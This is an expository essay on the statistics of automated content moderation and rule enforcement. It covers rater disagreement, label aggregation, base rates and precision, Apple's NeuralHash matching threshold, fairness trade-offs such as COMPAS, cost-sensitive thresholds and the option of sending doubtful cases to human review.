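If three of five raters call a post a threat and two do not, a classifier that flags it agrees with 60% of them and one that leaves it alone agrees with 40%. In general, if a share p of raters says "violation", a classifier can agree with at most the larger of p and 1 − p. It must disagree with at least the remaining share, min(p, 1 − p), which is the formula for the unavoidable error at x with p in place of η.

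Two raters drawn at random from a large population disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), since either may be the one who says "violation". For p = 0.6 this is 48%. Among the five raters it is 60%, because six of the ten pairs are split. A human moderator is subject to the same limit as a program. If a moderator and a colleague are both drawn at random from the population, the colleague will reverse nearly half of the moderator's decisions on such posts.

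A high average agreement rate can hide disagreement over the posts a classifier removes. If raters unanimously clear 940 of 1,000 posts and split 3 to 2 in favour of flagging the other 60, the best classifier agrees with the average rater 97.6% of the time, but 40% of raters object to each post it removes. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap in a well-known collection of toxic comments, where even a program that reproduced every official label would fall from a near-perfect score to a mediocre one when judged against individual raters.

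A vague rule can cause such a split among people with similar values. If a rule bans "promoting violence" without mentioning song lyrics, each rater has to guess whether its author meant to cover them. Adding a clause on lyrics should get most of these raters to agree. Raters with different values may read the clause the same way and still disagree about whether a given lyric is dangerous or demeaning. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement, which suggests that vagueness was not the only cause of disagreement.

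Precise wording can still produce agreement among people with different values. Raters who disagree about what is offensive can agree on whether a post contains a listed slur. But they then disagree about which words belong on the list, and whoever drafts the rule decides that.

### Remedies and what they assume

Majority vote assumes that each case has a right answer, that raters usually find it, and that they err independently. Five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time. But majority vote filters out sincere disagreement in the same way as error. If 80% of a population sincerely holds one view and 20% the other, the minority's view prevails on only 6% of randomly chosen five-person panels.

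A more refined method weights raters by their estimated reliability. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised it for medical records, where observers may report the same patient differently and nobody knows the true answer. The method starts with a rough guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate each rater's hit rate and false positive rate, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

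Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the majority is probably wrong. Recast as enforcement, it has a base rate of 20% and three raters:

| Rater | Hit rate | False positive rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Violation |
| B | 65% | 30% | Violation |
| C | 90% | 20% | Innocent |

For a violation, the base rate times the probability of these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. For an innocent case, the product is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), about 11%, despite the two-to-one vote for a violation. It is this low because violations are uncommon, A and B often flag innocent cases, and C rarely misses a violation.

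The multiplication is valid only if raters err independently on items with the same true label. Raters who share training or prejudices do not, so the model counts a shared mistake several times. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three AI raters, two of them closely related, in which assuming independence yields the wrong label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges gave about as much information as two independent ones, and that Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority vote on one dataset. The method may still be better than trusting one imperfect source. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much less harmful than treating an imperfect test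 as infallible.

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes one true label per case, so it treats raters who disagree on principle as inaccurate. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote and Dawid and Skene's model recovered the minority's true opinions less accurately. NUTMEG, which allows one true label per group, recovered most of them and still detected careless answers. It requires knowing each rater's group, and it assumes that all members of a group agree when they are paying attention. The simulated raters were designed to meet that assumption, but real groups will not meet it.

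Soft labels record how raters split instead of only the majority's choice. A 3 to 2 split becomes 0.6, and the classifier learns to predict that share. Training on majority labels would instead make it nearly certain about a post that divides people. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) measures this overconfidence by comparing a program's scores with labels drawn at random from the raters' answers. This approach of using soft labels assumes that the raters are numerous and representative. With only five raters, the standard error of a 60% share is 22 percentage points. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, pass on advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters. Even with 15, the standard error is about 13 points.

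A soft label of 0.6 is also ambiguous. It may mean that a post has a 60% chance of being a threat, in which case more information could show whether it is one. It may also mean that 60% of people would certainly call the post a threat, in which case more information may not resolve the disagreement. Under either reading, a platform must still remove the post or leave it up.

Models of individual raters use a record of who gave each label to predict how each person would label a new post. This requires many labels per person. Villate-Castillo and colleagues observe that most datasets have too few, and that the personal details that could compensate are sensitive and often unavailable.

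*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses such predictions to reach a verdict. An operator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws matching raters from its records, predicts each one's verdict, and combines the results. It can also report the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the outcome. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The method makes the choice of jury explicit, but it assumes that the operator has a legitimate claim to make that choice and that the predictions of individual verdicts are accurate.

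Rewriting a rule reduces disagreement among raters to the extent that they disagree about its wording, but it also makes old labels obsolete. In *Case as Judge* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu assembled 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, and a change of policy altered the labels on 10,000 of them. A classifier trained on the earlier labels would still have enforced the old policy on that fifth of the posts.

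### One authoritative reading or many

When a rule has an authoritative reading, like cases are treated alike and people can find out what the rule forbids before they post. Xiaohongshu's system, for example, maintains such a reading by comparing each new post with a library of past cases, each stored with its label and the reason for it. The system takes a vote among the labels of the cases that are similar enough, and if there are none, it sends the post to a person. When the policy changes, staff revise the stored cases, and the system applies the new policy without retraining.

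Jury learning can also offer consistency if the operator fixes the jury in advance. It gives users less notice of what will be penalized, because someone who has read the rule cannot easily predict how a simulated jury will vote. Someone who loses an account is also owed a reason that refers to the rule, and reporting that 58% of a simulated jury voted against them does not provide one.

The case for preserving disagreement is that any single reading reflects somebody's view. Gordon, Patel and colleagues object that using majority labels implicitly adopts the largest group's view, even on insults aimed mainly at a smaller group. An official reading can have the same bias, and nobody can check for it once the dissenting labels are gone. Disagreement also shows the enforcer which clauses need rewriting. Villate-Castillo and colleagues train a program to predict disagreement so that moderators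 can review the posts most likely to divide people.

These arguments mostly concern different stages of enforcement. To impose a sanction, an operator needs one published reading of the rule, which may clear the accused when the panel is divided. The people who write that reading, and those who hear appeals against it, need each panel member's verdict. Storing five labels per post costs the operator little more than storing one.

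## Base rates and the share of accusations that are false

When violations are rare, most of the people a classifier flags may be innocent, even if every label is correct. Innocent people then far outnumber violators, so wrongly flagging a small share of them can produce more false accusations than correct ones, even when the classifier catches a large share of violators.

### From hit rate to precision

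Write h for the hit rate, f for the false positive rate and π for the base rate. Flagged violations then make up a share πh of all cases, and flagged innocent cases make up a share (1 − π)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability that a violation leads to a flag into the probability that a flag indicates a violation. Dividing correct flags by incorrect ones gives a more convenient form:

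precision/(1 − precision) = π/(1 − π) × h/f

The left side is the odds that a flagged case is a violation, and π/(1 − π) is the odds before anyone looked at the score. A flag multiplies those odds by h/f. The table applies the formula to the numerical example, in which scores average 0 for innocent cases and 3 for violations.

| Base rate | Precision at threshold 1.5 (h = 93%, f = 6.7%) | Precision at threshold 3.03 (h = 49%, f = 0.12%) | Precision at threshold 4 (h = 16%, f = 0.003%) |
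|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 61% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 12% | 80% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 29% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 0.14% | 3.9% | 33% |

Suppose that 1% of the million cases are violations. The threshold of 1.5, which was best when the two groups were equally large, catches about 9,330 of the 10,000 violations and falsely accuses about 66,100 people, so only 12% of accusations are correct. The threshold with the fewest errors is now 1.5 + ln(99)/3, or 3.03, because there are 99 innocent cases for each violation. It catches about 4,870 violations and falsely accuses about 1,200 people, so 80% of accusations are correct. Total errors fall from about 66,800 to 6,300, but more than half of the violations now go undetected.

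People tend to overlook the base rate when they interpret a positive result. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. This is called the false positive paradox, in which most of the people a test flags can be healthy even though the test is right about 99% of everyone tested.

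### When the rule with the fewest errors flags nobody

The Bayes classifier flags a case only if η(x) is above one half. At a base rate of 1%, the case's features must be more than 99 times as common among violations as among innocent cases.

In the invented forum described earlier, 50% of threats and 5% of innocent messages named a time and place for an attack, a ratio of only ten to one. If 1% of a million messages are threats, 5,000 threats and 49,500 innocent messages name a time and place. Flagging them all would catch 5,000 threats but produce 49,500 false accusations. The rule with the fewest errors flags nothing, so it misses all 10,000 threats and has an error rate of 1%. Flagging messages that name a time and place reduces errors only if the base rate of threats is above one in eleven.

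With normal curves, some score is always high enough to justify a flag, but cases may almost never reach it. If violations scored on average only 1 point higher than non-violations, instead of 3, the best threshold would be about 5.1, and the system would flag fewer than one case in a million.

A rule that flags nobody is useless for enforcement, and an enforcer who considers missed threats much worse than false accusations would still flag some messages.

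### Do base rates doom mass screening?

Scientific American concludes that data mining to catch would-be terrorists will fail. It cites a rough calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier that gives tens of millions of false alarms for each real plot uncovered. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of scanning people's own devices, applies similar reasoning to private messages. People send many billions of messages a day, so a false positive rate of one in a thousand would leave millions of false alarms for someone to assess each day. High shares of false matches also occur in practice. When police used cameras at a 2017 football final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 matches were false.

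The arithmetic is correct for a given hit rate h and false positive rate f, but an operator can change both. For at least half of the flags to be right, h/f must be at least (1 − π)/π, the number of innocent cases per violation. A stricter threshold can achieve this when high scores are much more common among violations than among innocent cases, but it catches fewer violations. If one case in a million were a violation, the numerical example would need a threshold of about 5.9, which catches only about one violation in 500. Abelson and colleagues similarly argue that in child protection, without human screening, a bar high enough to keep alarms manageable would miss most of the serious cases.

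Another reply is to screen only cases that are already under suspicion. Doctors usually test people who have symptoms, and Scientific American notes that the disease is far more common among patients with a distinctive rash and a high fever. Suppose members of a forum report 20,000 of the million cases, including 4,000 of the 10,000 violations. The base rate among reported cases is 20%, and even the lenient threshold of 1.5 gives a precision of 78%. But nobody examines the other 6,000 violations. The 78% figure also depends on reported innocent cases scoring no higher than other innocent cases, and they probably do score higher, because people report messages that look like threats.

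The system can apply a second test to every case the first one flags. In the table below, the base rate is 1%, both tests use a threshold of 1.5, and the system acts only if both flag a case. In the last row, the system instead adds the two scores and uses the threshold that produces the fewest errors.

| Second test | Violations caught | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that repeats every verdict of the first | 9,330 | 66,100 | 12% |
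| Also flags half of the innocent cases that the first flagged | 8,710 | 33,100 | 21% |
| Errs independently of the first | 8,710 | 4,420 | 66% |
| Errs independently, with the two scores added | 8,500 | 670 | 93% |

The second test is equally accurate in every row that has one. Its value depends on how often it also flags the innocent people whom the first test flagged. If the same dark jokes trigger both tests, the second adds little.

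### Apple's thirty matches

A system can also wait for several hits before it acts. Apple (2021) planned to do this when searching photo libraries for known images of child sexual abuse. For every photo uploaded to iCloud Photos, the user's device would compute a perceptual hash, a short code that should stay the same when someone crops or compresses the picture. The device would compare the code with a list from child-safety organisations, and Apple could examine the matching photos only after an account had passed a threshold, initially thirty matches. Apple would then check those photos with a second hash, and an employee would look at reduced copies before reporting anyone.

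Apple's hash, NeuralHash, produced three false matches in a test on 100 million photos, and none on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million, which is about 33 times the rate measured on the 100 million photos, though Apple described the margin as two orders of magnitude. It also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest actual one, and set the threshold at thirty matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

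The table shows why repeated matches are such strong evidence. It assumes a billion innocent accounts with 10,000 photos each. At one false match per million photos, an account has 0.01 false matches on average. The middle column assumes false matches are independent. The last column uses the same average but assumes they come in batches of thirty, as they might if someone had taken many nearly identical pictures of one scene.

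| Matches required | Innocent accounts flagged, independent errors | Innocent accounts flagged, errors in batches of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 million | 333,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 333,000 |
| 3 | 165 | 333,000 |
| 30 | practically none | 333,000 |

Each additional match makes a false accusation far less likely if errors are independent, but if errors come in batches, a thirtieth match adds no evidence beyond the first. Even if only one false match in a thousand belonged to such a batch, the system would flag about 333 innocent accounts, whereas Apple's target implies an expected 0.001 accounts.

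Real photo libraries probably don't fully meet the assumption of independence. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on about 200,000 pictures without people and found no two different pictures with the same code. Among about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces, they found 12 false matches, and 270 when they blurred the photos heavily. Apple reproduced the results. An account's risk therefore depends on what its owner photographs, and someone whose library is full of portraits may face a much higher false-match rate than average.

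These counts are not directly comparable with Apple's, because they include matches between any two photos in the collection, while Apple counted matches with a fixed list. Twelve matches is about one per 1.7 billion pairs of unblurred faces. If Apple's list contained 100,000 similar portraits, roughly one innocent portrait in 17,000 would match something on it. A library of 10,000 portraits would then have about 0.6 false matches on average, and thirty would still be extraordinarily unlikely if they were independent. The higher error rate alone would therefore not bring such a library to the threshold, but it might reach it if false matches tended to occur together in the same library.

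The privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis objected in *Revisiting First Impressions* that Apple's test sample of 100 million photos was small beside the billions that people upload, and that Apple did not disclose what the photos showed or how long the list was. The objection about sample size seems weaker. With three false matches in 100 million, the true rate for photos of that kind is unlikely to exceed nine in 100 million, which is well below the rate Apple assumed. But a larger sample would not make up for testing photos unlike the ones people upload.

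Attackers could also break independence on purpose. Abelson and colleagues report that within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code becoming public, people had constructed harmless-looking images whose codes matched those of chosen targets. Anyone who knew codes on the list could make thirty images that matched them and send these to a victim. Apple intended its second hash to catch this, but the Educated Guesswork blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out that the second hash would help only if images that falsely matched on the first were unlikely to match on the second. The post calls for Apple to publish figures on this overlap. The employee who looked at the photos would be a more independent check and could stop a false report even if both hashes had failed.

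The threshold would also have missed offenders with as many as 29 listed images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that NeuralHash gave different codes to about 65% of the nearly identical portraits it should have matched. Apple withdrew the plan after criticism mostly about privacy and security. Lewis thought a verifiable error rate would have answered many technical objections, but not the moral objection that the system treated every customer as a potential criminal.

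Mass screening can still work when the base rate is low, but it needs stronger evidence. A match with a known picture can be strong enough even when offenders are very rare, whereas a few ambiguous words usually are not.

### Groups with different base rates

Solving the precision formula for the false positive rate gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to study fairness between groups:

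FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × hit rate

Suppose two groups of 100,000 people have base rates of 1% and 2%, and a classifier has a hit rate of 50% and a precision of 80% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 2% |
| Violations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations caught | 500 | 1,000 |
| Innocent people accused | 125 | 250 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.13% | 0.26% |

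An accusation is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent member of group B is twice as likely to face one. If group B had the same false positive rate as group A, with the same hit rate, its precision would rise to 89%, and accusations against group A would then be less reliable than those against group B. Chouldechova concludes that when base rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal miss rates.

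This work was prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of being arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Its maker replied that the scores were about equally reliable for both groups. In the Florida county studied, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. The identity shows that, if precision is equal, this difference alone makes the false positive rate for black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The hit rate was also higher for black defendants, at 72% against 52%, which contributes another factor of 1.4.

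Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores themselves, with no threshold applied. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for innocent people, and equal average scores across groups for violators. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

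Let a be the average score of innocent people and b the average score of violators. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate π, so πb + (1 − π)a = π. Rearranging gives a = π/(1 − π) × (1 − b). If two groups have different base rates but the same a and b, the equation can hold for both only when b = 1 and a = 0, which means every violator scores 1 and every innocent person scores 0.

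*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a classifier as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, the classifier violates some criterion outside the list, even when base rates are equal. However, the paper defines a criterion so broadly that a harmless difference in slang could count as a violation.

A fairness standard that tolerates small gaps in error rates offers little protection when violations are rare. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that many classifiers come close to equal precision, false positive rates and miss rates at once if the base rates differ only moderately. They suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in the false positive rate may be acceptable, depending on the use. The gap between groups A and B is only 0.13 percentage points, yet innocent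 people in group B are twice as likely to be accused as those in group A.

Other critics deny that unequal false positive rates show unfairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a caving trip whose organisers exclude people likely to be over six feet tall, judging only by stride length. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall, but the rule might wrongly exclude 40 of 80 shorter men and 20 of 100 shorter women because more men have long strides. Equalising these rates would require excluding some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) likewise defends a single threshold on accurately estimated risk, which holds everyone to the same standard when errors are equally harmful for all.

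*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of equalising false positive rates between two groups. With a common threshold of 0.50, the rate is 26.7% in one group and 9.3% in the other. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9%. This makes the rates nearly equal by wrongly flagging almost three times as many innocent people in the second group, without making anyone in the first better off.

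A single threshold can be unfair when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a common threshold would have treated women too harshly. The recorded base rates may also be wrong. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and if police watch one group more closely, its members will be rearrested more often for the same conduct.

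In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) takes a middle position. He treats unequal error rates as a warning sign to investigate, never as a constraint to satisfy, and considers explanations and appeals at least as important. This seems the best approach for rule enforcement. A doubled false positive rate burdens innocent people, whatever its cause. Better evidence or a higher threshold for everyone would reduce that burden, whereas accusing more innocent people in other groups would make the rates more equal without reducing it.

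### Unknown and shifting base rates

An operator rarely knows the base rate π before enforcement begins. In principle, the operator can calculate it from the share r of cases that the system flags, because r = πh + (1 − π)f and so π = (r − f)/(h − f). When violations are rare, this estimate is too sensitive to errors in f to be useful. At threshold 1.5, the system in the numerical example flags 7.5% of cases. If the operator believed the false positive rate was 7.5% instead of the true 6.7%, the formula would give a base rate of zero.

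Checking a random sample by hand is safer, but the sample has to be large. Ten violations in 1,000 cases are compatible with a base rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which puts precision at that threshold between about 7% and 20%. An operator who needs only the precision can check a random sample of flagged cases without knowing the base rate, but that sample gives no information about the violations the system missed.

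Scores that look like probabilities also depend on the base rate. Schnell warns that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI-written texts may mislead in a classroom where AI-written essays are much rarer. Suppose such a detector gives an essay a 98% probability of being AI-written, or odds of 49 to 1. If only 1% of the essays in the class are AI-written, the odds fall to 49 to 99, a probability of 33%. This correction works only if human and AI-written essays each look the same in the classroom as they did in the calibration data.

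Enforcement can change the base rate. If half of the violators in the numerical example stop, precision at threshold 3.03 falls from 80% to 67%, even though the program is unchanged and the rule is working. If the remaining violators also learn to disguise their messages, so that their average score falls from 3 to 2, precision drops to 38%. Because deterrence and evasion both lower precision, an operator who watches only precision could not tell them apart.

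Uneven checking can also make groups appear to offend at different rates when they don't. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a base rate of 1%, but moderators examine three times as many posts from one of them. They will find about three times as many violations there. An operator who divides violations found by group size, instead of by the number of posts examined, will conclude that this group offends three times as often. Checking that group even more would then appear to confirm the mistake.

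## Setting the threshold when one error costs more than the other

The Bayes classifier gives equal weight to false accusations and missed violations, but few enforcers would consider them equally bad. Someone wrongly banned from a forum may lose years of contacts, while a missed insult usually does little harm. Missing a credible death threat may be worse than making a false accusation. An enforcer who can say how much worse one error is than the other can calculate the best threshold.

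### The rule of least expected cost

Write C_FP for the cost of a false accusation and C_FN for the cost of a missed violation. Punishing a case with posterior probability η has an expected cost of (1 − η)C_FP, because the case is innocent with probability 1 − η. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of ηC_FN. Punishing is therefore cheaper exactly when

η > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is one half, as in the Bayes classifier. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the enforcer can measure them in money, hours or any other unit.

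The cost of an error can differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a card company that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because it annoys the customer. The company loses the full amount if it approves a fraud and earns 2% if it approves an honest purchase. For a $1,000 purchase, a wrong refusal is therefore $40 worse than approval, and a wrong approval is $1,020 worse than refusal. The company should refuse whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 40/1,060, or 3.8%, even though most customers it refuses near that threshold are honest. For a $50 purchase, the threshold is 23%. A platform might likewise act on weaker evidence against a threat that a million people will see, unless the harm of wrongly removing a post increases with its audience in the same proportion.

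Bayes' theorem turns the rule into a test of the evidence:

p₁(x)/p₀(x) > (1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common the features x are among violations as among innocent cases. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) uses this form because it separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate and the costs. At a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of ten, the features must be 990 times as common among violations. In the invented forum, naming a time and place for an attack was only ten times as common among threats, so at that cost ratio it would justify punishment only if more than half of all messages were threats.

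The same formula can justify acting on almost no evidence. In one of Kaplow's medical examples, the doctor should treat everyone even though four in five patients are healthy and the test is worthless, because treating a sick patient does 100 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm.

The table applies the rule to the numerical example, with a million cases of which 1% are violations.

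| Cost ratio | Punish when η exceeds | Score threshold | Caught | Falsely accused | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9% | 2.26 | 7,690 | 11,660 | 2,310 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.03 | 4,870 | 1,200 | 5,130 |
| 10 | 91% | 3.80 | 2,120 | 72 | 7,880 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.57 | 590 | 2 | 9,410 |

Suppose the true cost ratio is ten, so that one false flag costs as much as ten missed violations. Measured in missed violations, the threshold of 3.80 costs about 8,600 and flagging nobody costs 10,000. The threshold with the fewest errors, 3.03, costs about 17,200, so an enforcer who used it would do more harm than one who flagged nobody.

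A common shortcut is to leave the threshold at one half and train the program on data in which each innocent example counts ten times. Elkan proves that ten is the correct factor here, but argues that this reweighting has little effect on some standard learning methods. He recommends training on the original data and moving the threshold.

### Ten guilty for one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Pi, Parisi and Luppi observe in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) that courts avoid defining "reasonable doubt" but readily quote such ratios. They interpret the ratios as judges' estimates of the relative cost of the two errors, and propose telling jurors the probability of guilt that each ratio requires for conviction. For Blackstone's ratio, that probability is the 91%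 in the table.

*The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a 91% standard of proof can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just ten to one. The ratio depends on how well the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. In the numerical example, the standard produces about 110 missed violations for each false accusation.

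The cost ratio applies only to cases at the threshold. Ten in eleven of the cases that score almost exactly 3.80 are violations, so lowering the threshold slightly would catch ten more violations for each additional false accusation. At a cost ratio of ten, the benefit equals the harm. The totals also include all the cases far from the threshold, and their number depends on the two curves and the base rate. Every row in the table below uses a million cases and the 91% standard. Separation is the distance between the two groups' average scores.

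| Base rate | Separation | Falsely accused | Missed | Missed per false accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 72 | 7,880 | 110 |
| 50% | 3 | 5,840 | 116,000 | 20 |
| 99% | 3 | 2,310 | 11,700 | 5 |
| 99% | 1 | 9,630 | 2,590 | 0.3 |

In the last row, nearly everyone is guilty and the evidence is weak. The system then punishes almost everyone, including 96% of the innocent, and still meets the 91% standard.

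An enforcer could instead insist on exactly ten missed violations per false accusation. In the example with a 1% base rate, this requires a threshold of about 3.24, at which the enforcer misses about 5,940 violations and falsely accuses 594 people. At a cost ratio of ten, these errors have a total cost of about 11,900, which is more than the cost of flagging nobody. DeKay accordingly sees nothing wrong with stating standards of proof as probabilities, and instead faults the aim of achieving a particular ratio of errors.

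*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) also rejects the error ratio as a way to set the standard, and instead compares an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. If each missed violation in the example harms one innocent person, the first risk is 0.007% and the second is 0.8%. This comparison includes the victims, whom Blackstone's phrase leaves out, but someone must still judge how bad each outcome is.

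### Capping the false positive rate

Sometimes nobody can quantify the harm of a wrongful ban, or the people concerned cannot agree on a figure. The enforcer can then set a cap, α, on the false positive rate and catch as many violations as the cap allows. This approach is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who showed in 1933 that the best rule under such a cap is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio. In the numerical example, a cap of one in 10,000 innocent cases gives a threshold of 3.72, at which the system catches about 2,360 violations and falsely accuses 99 people.

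Every cap therefore implies a cost ratio, here about 7.9. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses this link to meet caps on several kinds of error by adjusting their costs. The implied ratio changes with the base rate. If violations rise from 1% of cases to 10%, the cap keeps the threshold at 3.72, and the implied cost ratio rises to 86. An enforcer who holds the cost ratio at ten would instead lower the threshold from 3.80 to 3.00, since a high score is more likely to come from a violation. An innocent person's risk of a false accusation would then rise about nineteenfold, to 0.135%, because other people are offending more. Anyone who thinks innocent people are owed a fixed level of protection has a reason to prefer the cap even when the costs are known.

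*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives the more usual reason for a cap, which is that costs are often hard to quantify. Uncertainty about costs is harmless when every plausible ratio leads to the same action, but in the example different ratios lead to different actions. Someone who knows only that the ratio lies between 1 and 100 could justify anywhere from 1,200 false accusations to two. With a cap, users at least get a promise that they can understand and an auditor can check.

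The choice of α is still a value judgment, and a strict cap may leave most violations undetected. It also matters whether the cap applies to each post or to each member. If errors are independent, a cap of one false accusation per 10,000 innocent posts allows a nearly 10% chance that a member who writes 1,000 such posts a year will be falsely accused at least once.

A threshold that meets a cap on false positives in a test sample may still exceed it in use, as *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns. Suppose the cap is one in 10,000, and an enforcer checks 100,000 innocent cases and picks the threshold that flags exactly ten of them. The true rate of false positives will exceed the cap about 58% of the time by chance alone. A threshold that flags only four of the 100,000 reduces that chance to about 3%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics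 (NP-ROC)* (2016) builds in a margin of this kind, so that the true rate stays below the cap with high probability. The stricter threshold also misses some additional violations.

### Why the scores have to be right

The cost rule compares a score with 0.91, so it works only if the score is a calibrated probability. Suppose an overconfident program gives 100 cases a score of 0.95, but only 80 are violations. Flagging them all causes 20 false accusations, which are as bad as 200 missed violations, while flagging none would have missed only 80.

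Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a popular family, typically produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but still tend to rank cases in the right order. For such classifiers, he recommends finding the threshold by experiment. The enforcer takes a sample of checked cases with the same base rate as the real population, adds up the cost of the errors at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the lowest total. An enforcer who caps false positives likewise needs only a sensible ranking and a measured false positive rate.

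When false accusations are rare, measuring how often they happen requires checking many cases. At the threshold of 3.80, a random sample of 100,000 cases would contain about seven false accusations, too few to distinguish a good threshold from one that falsely accuses twice as many people. Checking only flagged cases takes less work, but the enforcer also needs to check some cases just below the threshold to find out whether lowering it would be better. Whoever checks the cases has to be more accurate than the labellers whose mistakes the program may have learned.

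### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Instead of punishing or leaving a case alone, the system can pass it to someone else to decide. This is called the reject option, and C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for it. Suppose a false accusation carries a loss of 10, a missed violation 1, and a review that always finds the truth 0.5. For a case with posterior probability η of being a violation, the expected loss is η for leaving it alone, 10(1 − η) for punishing, and 0.5 for review. Leaving it alone therefore has the lowest expected loss below η = 0.5, and punishing has the lowest above η = 0.95, where 10(1 − η) falls below 0.5. The system should send everything in between to review.

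| Million cases, 1% violations | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 0 | 4,490 |
| Violations caught | 2,120 | 4,870 |
| People falsely accused | 72 | 30 |
| Total cost | 8,600 | 7,670 |

Reviewing fewer than one case in 200 more than doubles the number of violations caught and cuts false accusations by more than half. Total cost falls by only 11%, because the reviews cost about 2,250. Under the rule, the expected cost of an automatic decision is at most 10/11 of the cost of a missed violation, so if a review cost more than that, no case would be worth reviewing.

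Real reviewers make mistakes, and some cannot help at all. A reviewer who sees only the features x can at best know η(x). Whatever this reviewer decides, the expected cost is at least the smaller of η(x) and 10(1 − η(x)), which the program could have achieved alone, and the review itself adds to that cost. Review can lower the total expected cost only if the reviewer has further evidence or interprets the same evidence better than the program does, for example by recognising a quotation from a film.

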